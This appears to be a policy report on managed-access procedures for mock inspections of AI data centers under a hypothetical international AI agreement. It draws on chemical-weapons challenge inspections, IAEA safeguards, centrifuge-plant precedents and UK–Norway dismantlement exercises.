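# Managed access procedures for mock inspections of AI data centers

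## What would inspectors need to learn in an AI data center, and what must stay hidden?

Managed access is a set of procedures that limit what inspectors see or measure at a sensitive site while still letting them verify what they came to verify. States developed such procedures for chemical plants and nuclear sites, where inspectors looking for banned activity could also learn a commercial process or a weapon design. AI data centers, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, pose a similar problem. A government that has agreed to limit its AI development might be willing to prove how many chips are in a building, but it will not show a rival the models running on them.

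The host is the state and the operator whose site the inspectors visit. The inspectors come from another state or an international body and check the site against a declaration, the host's formal statement of what the site contains and does. A mock inspection rehearses such a visit at a real or simulated site. One team plays the inspectors and another plays the host. A control team, which knows the truth about the site, scores both.

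Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe the aim as giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorized training run without revealing which tasks the chips perform. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, sets a stricter standard, under which the host discloses only what both sides agreed on beforehand and confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted.

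### From the chip to the data hall

The basic unit of an AI data center is the AI chip, or accelerator, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. Several chips share a server. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes a server built as a flat tray with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors. Eighteen of these trays, plus nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs to one another, make a rack of 72 GPUs. Rows of racks fill a data hall.

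Four separate networks run through such a site. NVLink connects the GPUs inside one rack and carries the most data per second. The cluster interconnect joins racks so that thousands of GPUs can work on one job. A tenant access network leads to storage and the rest of the data center, and a management network lets the operator configure the machines. NVLink and the cluster interconnect hold the evidence of whether the chips can train a large model together. Parts of the model also cross those links during training, so a device that reads the traffic there would have access to secrets.

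A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them or more. They are kept in the storage system between jobs and in GPU memory while the model runs. A 72-GPU rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB300* specifications. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would fill one terabyte. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference explains that the computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights, so the machine running the model holds customers' questions and the model's answers as well as the weights.

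Code and customer files are also kept in storage, but copies end up elsewhere. Each tray has up to nine drives of its own, where operators keep short-lived logs and cached software. The job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, keeps longer-lasting records of who used which chips and when. It typically runs on control machines away from the GPU racks.

All the worked examples use the same invented facility. It has four data halls, each with 350 racks of 72 chips, which makes 25,200 chips per hall and 1,400 racks and 100,800 chips in total. That would be about one in 200 of the world's frontier AI chips, based on the figure of 20.2 million that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites from the research group Epoch AI. The racks would contain 25,200 trays and up to 226,800 drives. No inspection team could read all the drives, and no host would allow it.

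### Three facts to confirm

According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors could ask for chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, approved chip models, security measures, records of training runs and signs of tampering. Much of this information would help establish how many chips there are, how they are connected and what type of work they do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has rules that depend on each of these facts. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, but the draft is still useful here because its rules include specific numbers.

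Inspectors need an accurate chip count to check compliance with the rule on declared sites. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips must be in a declared facility. States would submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. A single 72-chip rack exceeds the limit, so a host that secretly moved one rack from the invented facility to an undeclared building would break the rule. To detect this from the count, inspectors would have to notice a shortfall of less than 0.1%. A rougher count would be enough under a looser rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and a thousand chips is about 14 racks.

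Cluster configuration means how many chips are connected, by which links and at what bandwidth. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if they are networked to work together, or if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. A single interconnect port, one of four on a tray in NVIDIA's GB300 rack, runs at 800 gigabits per second, 32 times that limit. Regulating bandwidth makes sense because chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls fast links a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose limiting bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep fast internal links, but its connection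 to everything else would be able to carry text answers and too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors enforcing that rule would mainly check cables and ports.

Workload type is the broad class of work a chip is doing, such as training, inference (running a trained model) or idling. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure computing) but allows inference with existing models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that threshold. On the same assumptions, 100,800 chips would need less than three hours, even if they were no faster than an H100. A real run would take longer because it would not scale perfectly, but it could still finish overnight between two days of inspection. At a site this large, inspectors therefore could not verify the training ban from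 a chip count and wiring diagram alone, even if both were perfect.

Even the workload type is limited evidence. Baker and colleagues consider classification from high-level measurements, such as power draw, too coarse for rules that ban some kinds of training and permit others. The same problem arises in the draft treaty, which allows training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations with approval but would require developers to give its technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. Managed access built around three facts therefore suits a flat ban or a cap much better than a licensing system.

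### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Each check can fail in two ways.

Suppose the host declares that the third hall of the invented facility runs inference for customers. The declaration may be false because the hall is training a model. Or it may be true, but the work may still break a rule, for instance because the model has not had a required safety test. The host may also leave out some of the work its declared chips do, or own chips that it never declared. Those chips could be hidden behind a false wall in the same building or kept in another province.

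Inspectors can look for omitted work through compute accounting, which checks that the declared uses add up to all the computing the chips could have done. The invented facility has about 2.4 million chip-hours to account for each day. A run at the draft treaty's threshold takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours at H100 speed. Completed in one day, it would be conspicuous because it would use more than a tenth of that day's total. Spread over a month, it would use about 0.4% of capacity, and an estimate based on power meters would have to be very accurate to expose it.

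Inspections of known sites do little to find chips hidden elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. They estimate that satellite surveillance is reliable only for facilities above 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 H100s. They also note that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers sites with only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though Epoch AI never aimed to include small sites. An on-site count can still help indirectly, because if a serial number appears in sales records but not on any declared rack, investigators know to look for that chip elsewhere.

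### What the host protects

Model weights are the most important thing to keep hidden. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy institute RAND, calls them an AI organization's "crown jewels", since a thief obtains the product of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing and can then use the model almost without restraint. Code is nearly as sensitive because it contains the training methods. Customer data may include medical files, business plans or military secrets. Customer identities also need protection, because a rival could learn from a list of who rents how many chips which companies and ministries are building what.

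Hosts also have reason to hide hardware that inspectors would walk past. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets that covered Google's custom TPU chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a Google-designed network card. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of documents over about a year, so the case shows that such designs are valuable, but not how much a visitor could learn by walking through. The cooling layout is less sensitive, but it shows how densely the operator packs its chips and where a saboteur could shut down a hall. Guard posts, locks and camera positions would be useful to both saboteurs and thieves.

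These secrets leak by different routes, and the route determines the remedy.

| What the host protects | What a visitor could see or hear | What only measurement or records would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Practically nothing | Contents of drives and memory; traffic on the links between chips |
| Code and training methods | Open screens, whiteboards, staff conversations | Stored files, detailed activity logs |
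| Customer data | Open screens | Storage, memory, network traffic |
| Customer identities | Names on racks, cages and screens | Scheduler and billing records |
| Network design | Cable routes, switch models, port labels | Configuration files, traffic measurements |
| Custom chips | Exposed boards and part numbers | Scans of the chip, fine-grained power readings |
| Cooling | Pipe layout, gauges | Temperature and flow records |
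| Physical security | Guard posts, locks, camera positions | Entry logs, site plans |

The sharpest contrast is between weights and training methods. An inspector can't memorize a terabyte of weights but can remember an idea about how to train a model, and a later RAND report warns that such insights can leak through conversations or a screen in view. Covering labels and screens, fixing the route and limiting who may talk to whom would deal with most of the middle column. These measures do nothing about the right-hand column, where the host has to restrict the instruments and the records themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that a network tap or a power sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that both sides vet the same simple, open designs and that the host physically limit what the devices can transmit.

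The three facts are not equally risky to reveal. Inspectors can establish much of the chip count and the wiring by eye, though they may have to open a tray to read serial numbers. They can't see the type of work from the aisle, so they need measurements or records, which put the weights and the customer data at risk. Baker and colleagues likewise regard declarations of who owns computing as less sensitive than declarations of how the owner uses it. A host will probably agree to a chip count long before it agrees to a power meter, although the meter is more useful for verifying a ban on large training runs.

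### Why rehearse

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable today. It also cites an auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The framework describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Physical inspection is therefore practical today as long as the host is honest.

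Some hosts will try to deceive inspectors. Wasil and colleagues name hidden hardware and doctored logs as the obvious ways to defeat a visit, and US prosecutors allege that something close to hiding hardware has already happened. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have found every server present. One of the men allegedly posed during the inspection as an assistant from a local law firm.

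Baker and colleagues expect technical checks on chip use to remain open to circumvention until research advances, and they call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to cheat. A mock inspection can serve both purposes before a treaty depends on the outcome. The control team knows which racks are dummies and which logs are false, so it can count what the inspectors missed. It can also question them afterwards to find out whether they learned anything that should have stayed hidden. A real inspection doesn't provide this information, since a host that got away with cheating will not report it and an inspector who saw too much has good reason not to say so.

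## How do chemical and nuclear inspectors work inside sites that keep secrets?

A mock inspection needs rules for managed access, and two treaty systems already have them. One bans chemical weapons, which a factory can make with much the same equipment it uses for pesticides. Under the other, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with civilian nuclear programs do not turn their uranium or plutonium into weapons.

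### A challenge inspection, step by step

Most inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are routine visits to declared sites. A state that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors go at short notice to a site it names in the other state, whether or not that site has been declared. Part X of the treaty's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure.

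The accusing state has to describe the site, name the treaty provision it thinks the host has broken and supply the information behind its concern. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, then has 12 hours to block the request by a three-quarters majority. If it doesn't, an inspection team sets out. The team may not include citizens of the accusing state or the host, though the accusing state may send an observer.

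The first negotiation is over the site's perimeter. The accusing state draws one that runs at least 10 meters outside any building and doesn't cut through existing security fences. The host can accept it or propose a larger one that contains all of it. If the two sides can't agree, the host takes the inspectors to its proposed perimeter and the talks continue there. If they still haven't agreed after 72 hours, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still give access inside the original one.

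| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns which site the team will inspect | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team reaches the point of entry |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after the point of entry (24 for a declared site) |
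| Team gets inside | 108 hours after the point of entry |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base |
| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection ends |

While they wait, the inspectors may work in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, where they may film the exits, log traffic, take air and soil samples, and point instruments at the site. They may also check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

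A data center under an AI treaty would probably be a declared site, where the wait is shorter. At declared chemical plants, the host has 24 hours to bring the team to the perimeter, and the briefing that follows can last up to three hours. If the same limits applied to the invented facility, with 12 hours' notice, up to 39 hours would pass before inspectors entered a hall. In that time, its chips could complete about 14 training runs at the draft treaty's threshold, assuming H100 speed and perfect scaling. The host would more likely stop a banned run and spend the 39 hours removing evidence of it. A tray of four GPUs would fit in a private car, and the host would not have to log departing vehicles until a full day after the warning.

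These limits make more sense for a chemical plant, where a host would struggle to remove reactors and decontaminate pipes in a day or two.

### What the host may cover, and what it owes in return

Before going in, the inspectors attend a briefing on the site, where the host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place. Part X lists seven protective measures and allows others.

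Four of these measures limit what a visitor might see. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, cover individual items such as computers, and log off computers and turn off devices that show data. Under a fifth, the host may restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so the analysis acts as a simple information barrier.

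The remaining two measures limit how many inspectors enter and where they go. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Under random selective access, inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, and the same rule can apply to rooms and their contents. The host keeps most of the site closed but cannot be sure which parts inspectors will choose. If the invented facility had a violation in one of its four halls and inspectors could pick two, the host would have a 50% chance of being caught, provided an inspector in that hall could see the violation.

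Inspectors give up little when a chemical plant logs off its computers, because the evidence is in tanks and pipes. In a data center much of the evidence is in the computers, so a host that turned off every display and logged out of the job scheduler could leave inspectors with only rows of cabinets to look at. A data center version of the list would have to specify which screens the host may turn off and what replaces them.

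The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host that gives less than full access to make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern by other means. The host must also try to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the alleged violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host chooses the method and may take constitutional limits on searches into account. It may not use national security as an excuse to conceal a violation.

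Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, record nothing clearly unrelated to the concern, and discard any irrelevant material they have already collected. The host can ask for confidential details to be removed from the draft report, but the treaty's secretariat decides. The accusing state's observer goes only where the host allows but has a right to contact that state's embassy throughout. An AI company might worry most about this observer, since a rival's expert could understand at a glance what an ordinary inspector would overlook.

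A host can still refuse to let inspectors into part of a site. The main consequence is that the final report must include an assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave and whether the team could do its job. Other governments then have to decide what the refusal means.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has seen these rules applied to a host that was hiding chemical weapons. The threat of an inspection may have deterred cheating, or governments may have decided that an accusation was too risky, especially if the inspectors might find nothing. The limited evidence on how the rules work comes from trial inspections.

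### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have far more practice. Under ordinary safeguards, they audit the uranium and plutonium that a state has declared, and on routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had already been inspecting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can adopt. The NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) reprints the protocol.

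A state that adopts the protocol declares much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. It also grants complementary access, meaning visits beyond normal inspections. The IAEA can make these visits selectively to look for undeclared material and activities, follow up a question or inconsistency, or confirm that a closed facility is still closed. It may not use them to check the whole declaration mechanically.

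Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice, stating the reason for the visit and the planned activities. If they are already on a site for other work, they can ask to see any place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. When the visit concerns an inconsistency, the host normally gets a chance to explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Visits take place in working hours unless the host agrees otherwise. The host may send escorts, but the escorts may not slow the inspectors down.

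The protocol also sets what inspectors may do at each type of location. On a nuclear site they can look around, use radiation detectors, apply seals and take environmental samples, often by wiping dust from surfaces. At mines and other places that hold nuclear material, they can also count items and examine records. At declared research or manufacturing locations they can look around, take samples and read relevant production and shipping records. At a location the IAEA picks elsewhere in the country, inspectors start with environmental samples, and they may look around or use detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question.

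Under Article 7, a host can request managed access to keep weapons-relevant knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Unlike Part X, Article 7 doesn't list permitted covers, so the host and the IAEA have to agree on the methods themselves.

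IAEA guidance gives the example of a marked route that avoids hazardous areas but still lets inspectors understand what a building is for. The host can say in its declaration which places may need such arrangements, so the two sides can start to work through disagreements well before inspectors arrive. Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors read sensitive design documents on the host's premises, and the documents stay there, normally at the facility, under an IAEA seal. An AI company could keep network diagrams or scheduler records in the same way, so that inspectors could look at them again but not take them away.

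The United States negotiated an exclusion in its version of the protocol, which came into force in 2009, for activities of direct national security significance and related locations and information. The exclusion did little damage to nuclear safeguards, because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. A similar exclusion would do much more damage to an AI agreement between rival powers. If either side could exempt any data hall that did military or intelligence work, it could hide a banned training run there.

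### Two hours to open the centrifuge hall

The closest precedent for inspecting a data hall is the inspection of gas centrifuge plants, which predates the Additional Protocol. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a plant connects thousands of these machines with pipes into groups called cascades. The same machines can produce reactor fuel, typically with 3 to 5% uranium-235, or weapons material at around 90%, depending largely on how the operator connects them and how often the gas passes through. Inspectors wanted to know whether a plant declared for reactor fuel was making anything more highly enriched. They had to find out without learning the centrifuge design, which operators kept secret because it was valuable to competitors and could help a state build a bomb.

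The Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked on this problem between 1980 and 1983. It brought together Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

The participants agreed to give inspectors "limited frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. Inspectors did most of their work outside the halls on regular visits. Several times a year, at moments the operator could not predict, they asked to go in, and the operator had two hours to admit them. Keeping inspectors out of the halls and having them measure the uranium entering and leaving would have been the simplest way to protect the design, but an operator could have defeated that check with undeclared uranium, since neither the extra feed nor the extra product would have appeared in the accounts.

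Inside, the inspectors followed an agreed route. They looked for changes in the pipework and could measure radiation, while the casings kept the rotors out of sight. From the 1990s they also wiped surfaces to collect dust, because a laboratory can identify particles of highly enriched uranium long after production has stopped.

If the pipes still matched the declared layout and the measurements showed no high enrichment, the inspectors could conclude with reasonable confidence that the operator was using the hall as declared. They did not need to know what the rotors were made of or how fast they spun. Their visit could not rule out another plant elsewhere.

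The two-hour limit gave an operator time to put away drawings and cover sensitive equipment, but hardly enough to rebuild a cascade and remove the traces. A similar limit would help inspectors verify some facts about a data center. The trays in the invented facility have 100,800 interconnect ports between them. To unplug them all in two hours, each member of a crew of 50 would have to pull a cable every 3.6 seconds. A host could isolate groups of chips faster by disconnecting a few central switches or changing their settings, so finding a cluster disconnected would not prove that it had been disconnected all week. But inspectors could be fairly sure that the racks and most of the cables they saw had been there when they called.

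### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, Brazil and the IAEA publicly disagreed over how much equipment an operator may hide from inspectors. Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges developed by its navy. It put panels in front of the centrifuges to protect what it described as its own technology, but the IAEA wanted to see more of them. Brazil had accepted full safeguards but had not adopted the Additional Protocol, so the two sides could not rely on the protocol's managed access provision, Article 7.

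Some outside experts wondered whether the panels hid a design copied from Urenco, the European enrichment company. Inspectors visited in October, and by late November the two sides had reached a compromise. The centrifuges stayed covered, but Brazil gave inspectors a better view of the pipes and valves around them. The plant formally opened in 2006.

Under the compromise, inspectors could still trace the pipes and measure the uranium entering and leaving, so they could check that the plant was making only low-enriched uranium and that no uranium had gone missing. They could not tell who had designed the centrifuges, but safeguards did not require them to know.

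A more relevant loss was that the panels made it harder to judge independently how much each machine could enrich. An operator whose machines can do more than it declares could use the spare capacity to process undeclared uranium. Covering chips would create the same problem. Inspectors could count the boxes under the cloth correctly and still badly underestimate the computing power if each box held a chip several times faster than the declared model.

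Brazil and the IAEA also had time to argue, because the plant had not yet started enriching uranium and there was no evidence to lose. A dispute over panels in a working data center would be a much bigger problem, because training could continue during the negotiations. The parties would therefore need to agree on the panels in a facility-specific document before the first inspection.

### Uranium leaves dust, and a training run may not

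*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the analogy. For inspections, the analogy is weakest on physical evidence.

The IAEA warns states in its guidance that environmental samples from a building on a nuclear site may reveal work that ended long ago, and suggests that states mention such work in their declarations. Chemical weapons agents also leave breakdown products behind. Inspectors in both fields can therefore detect a violation after it has ended, often from a sample that reveals little else.

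Inspectors cannot take a wipe sample from a GPU that would show what it computed earlier. An operator can stop a training job in seconds. The chips then cool down, and their memory is erased when the power goes off. Logs and saved files remain, but the host controls them and may have altered them. The most durable product of a training run is its weights, but the host can copy them elsewhere and delete the originals, and inspectors are not supposed to see them.

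Computing is also harder to account for than nuclear material. If a kilogram of uranium is missing from the books, it still exists somewhere and inspectors can look for it, but an unexplained hour of computing leaves no material to find. Compute accounting therefore depends on someone having made a trustworthy record at the time.

This difference affects how often inspectors need to come. Suppose they visit the invented facility on 12 randomly chosen days a year. A training run that lasts one day has about a 3% chance of coinciding with a visit, and even then the host could stop it during the two-hour wait. If the host instead rewires a hall for a month and cannot undo the work quickly, the chance of at least one visit in that time is about 64%. Surprise visits are therefore a reasonable check on chips and wiring, but a poor check on workload unless an instrument or log has been running between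 visits.

### Two warnings from arms control

Two essays from the second half of 2026 question how AI researchers use the nuclear record. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) criticizes these researchers for moving too freely between two activities. One is the IAEA's work inside individual states, checking for diversion of civilian nuclear material. The other is arms control between states, in which each party judges whether the other is respecting agreed limits. Arms control has no standard form. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works from a distance.

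The countries in the Hexapartite centrifuge project were allies or close partners, and they had good commercial reasons to show that their plants were peaceful. A data center agreement between the United States and China would be mostly arms control. Each side would assume that some of the other's inspectors reported to an intelligence service, and would know that it would have to grant at home any access it demanded abroad. So the Hexapartite rules show that managed access can work technically around secret machines, but they are weak evidence that rivals would agree to it.

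Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case. Governments find extreme scenarios harder to dismiss when a technology's possible consequences are greater, and AI has many such scenarios. They interpret nuclear history as showing that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to strong verification, although technology has limited it too.

Daley's more specific argument in *Proving the Negative* (2026) begins in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than any finding from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

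Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs. He first warns that useful evidence about chips, links and utilization could also reveal secrets, including how fast a state can mobilize its computing power and which buildings are used for national security work.

He also warns that data that looks harmless can reveal more as analysis improves. Regular reports of total chip use could show the timing of a lab's experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A host has to worry about what future AI systems might extract from data it hands over today.

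Daley's third warning is about the standard of proof. Opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and each camp chose the assumptions that suited it. He expects the same fight over the minimum size of undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to detect.

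Daley worries most that these problems make one another worse. A host that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt. Critics use the doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. The first part of this pattern occurred at Resende, where panels meant to protect a design made outsiders more suspicious. The IAEA accepted a clearer view of the pipes, which shows that the cycle can stop. But Brazil was not facing a rival that feared losing an arms race, and Daley has good reason to expect less patience between Washington and Beijing.

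### Which rules to borrow

The most valuable rule in both treaties is that a host that hides something must help answer the inspectors' question another way. The rule works for covered server racks as well as centrifuges, and it gives both sides an alternative to demanding or refusing more access in Daley's cycle. In a good data center procedure, the two sides would agree beforehand on another way to check whatever the host covers. If the host hides the serial numbers, for example, it could let inspectors pick a few trays at random for a closer look.

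Random selection is still a good method despite the warnings, because it limits what inspectors learn without letting the host choose what they see. Agreed routes, escorts who may not cause delays, and keeping sensitive documents on site under seal are also still good methods. Short-notice access is worth copying for chips and cables, preferably with the two-hour limit from the nuclear rules, because the chemical treaty's much longer timetable would give a data center host too much time.

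The promise not to record irrelevant information protects the host less well, because it can't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw or reveal a hidden function in a measuring device. Daley wants monitoring channels to have "filterability", which means that they separate the answer about compliance from everything else by technical means, and that the host can check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this can be done for frontier computing against a hostile state. Part X comes closest with its rule that chemical samples may be analysed only for the presence or absence of listed substances.

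Inspections also can't be the main way to catch a banned training run in time. As Daley points out, detecting the run after the developer has finished and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. His proposal includes monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process. On-site inspectors would then have a narrower job, such as checking that the monitoring devices are intact and that all the declared chips are connected to them.

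Both essays support technical work before a treaty is in sight. Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, possibly starting with national or unofficial exercises, and wants the participants to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating they will test. For a mock inspection, that means deciding before anyone enters the building whether the inspectors must find one missing rack out of 1,400 or only a thousand missing chips. Otherwise either side could change the standard after seeing the results.

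## What did earlier mock inspections find?

Governments have rehearsed inspections of secret sites for decades, often for treaties that did not exist yet. Most of these exercises tested whether inspectors could follow an agreed procedure at a sensitive site and reach a conclusion that both sides accepted. The exercises involving nuclear warheads used a weak radioactive source instead of a real warhead.

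| Exercise | Site | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Norway visit, December 2008 | Mock weapons laboratory in Norway | Norway as host, UK as inspectors | Inspection plan agreed in principle |
| UK–Norway inspection, June 2009 | Same laboratory | Same roles | High confidence |
| UK–Norway visit, December 2010 (three days) | Low-security building at a British nuclear weapons site | UK as host, Norway as inspectors | Tasks completed, low confidence |
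| Test ban field exercise, November–December 2014 (five weeks) | Nearly 1,000 square kilometers of Jordan | Fictional host state, international inspectors | Near full-scale inspection completed |
| LETTERPRESS, October 2017 | RAF Honington, England | UK, US, Norway, Sweden | Two follow-up research programs |
| NuDiVe, September 2019 (one week) | Research center in Jülich, Germany | Experts from at least 11 countries | Organizers judged multinational inspection possible |
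| NuDiVe, April 2022 (five days) | Same building | Experts from 11 countries | Inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement |
| Menzingen, March 2023 | Former Swiss air-defense base | UN researchers with Swiss and US partners | Procedure for confirming absence of weapons worked |

### Trials at chemical plants and military bases

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention ran trial inspections in their own countries. Some sent inspectors into working chemical plants, where companies worried about revealing trade secrets. Britain held practice challenge inspections at its military sites. These trials suggested that a host could admit inspectors almost anywhere if it was allowed to cover sensitive items first, and the treaty gave hosts that right.

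The trials continued after the treaty took effect. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) lists eight countries that had held them, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States. It also records a workshop where John Walker of the British Foreign Office presented the lessons from British government sites. The main lesson was that staff can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepare carefully.

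Walker advised hosts to look up answers they didn't know rather than give wrong or incomplete ones, and to meet the inspectors twice a day to settle problems. He also warned them against seeming too eager to help, because it made inspectors suspect that the host was steering them. An AI company that offered a polished tour of its best-documented hall might raise the same suspicion. He advised inspectors to go straight to the areas of concern and not to let their equipment dominate the inspection.

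All these trials used teams of about ten people. Tucker thought that a large site might need many more. In the workshop's invented case, 30 inspectors went to a 700-acre chemical complex, but they could not arrive together because the only two airlines flying there had ten free seats per flight. In the invented AI facility, each inspector on a team of ten would have 140 racks to cover.

### A helpful host and an unhelpful one

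Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another country had dismantled some. In their exercises, a fictional country called Torland had promised to dismantle its ten "Odin" bombs, and another, Luvania, would watch it dismantle one. The partners swapped their real roles for the first two exercises, so Norway played Torland, the nuclear power.

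On the first visit, in December 2008, the inspectors toured the site and negotiated the rules for a full inspection with the hosts. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) calls the dry run a month earlier "indispensable" because it had exposed a lot of unfinished work. During the talks, the hosts agreed to many requests only in principle and referred them to a higher authority. Both teams left thinking they had settled most issues.

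The UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) describes the inspectors' return visit in June 2009, when the teams still had to negotiate over building plans, photographs, serial numbers and measurements of the weapon. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and had them (notionally) change clothes. They also covered sensitive objects and marked off-limits areas. The inspectors took notes on numbered pads, and the hosts read the notes before releasing them. Outside the secure area, the inspectors had a room where they could use their own computers.

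The hosts supplied and operated all the equipment in the secure area. The most important device was an information barrier that the two countries had designed together. It measured the radiation from a closed container, showed a green light if it detected the declared material or a red light if it did not, and then deleted the data. The light was green all four times the inspectors used it. They reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process.

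But the inspectors could not tell whether the object had been an Odin bomb in the first place. The organizers call this the "initialization problem". Inspectors in a data center could face the same problem. They might follow a sealed server tray from a hall to a shredder without losing sight of it and still not know whether it held the declared chips.

The hosts in the exercise also had too few people to guard the inspectors and help them at the same time, and some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The UK-Norway Initiative suggested assigning some escorts to a particular area, object or activity, so that each would need to know only the agreements that applied to it. This would suit a data center, where the person who understands the cooling system may not know what an inspector is allowed to learn about the network.

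Seals caused more trouble than expected. The inspectors marked each one with glitter set in glue, photographed the random pattern and later compared photographs to check whether the seal had been swapped. The comparison worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and applying and checking so many took a long time. If a seal took one minute to apply, sealing all 25,200 trays in the invented AI facility would take 420 hours. Sealing the 1,400 racks instead would take about 23 hours, but the host would have to break a rack's seal whenever one of its trays needed repair.

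The organizers also realized that a host could reveal a secret through a series of individually harmless answers. They suggested that a host might agree to requests only in principle until it had seen them all. That protects the host, but it also explains how two teams could leave the 2008 visit with so much unsettled. Requiring inspectors to submit their full list of requests well before the visit would leave less unsettled.

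For the December 2010 exercise, the planners made the host less helpful. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2012), Torland, now played by the British, put security first, had little experience of inspections and only reacted to requests. Norwegian experts, some of whom had worked as chemical weapons inspectors, spent one day negotiating and one day visiting a storage building.

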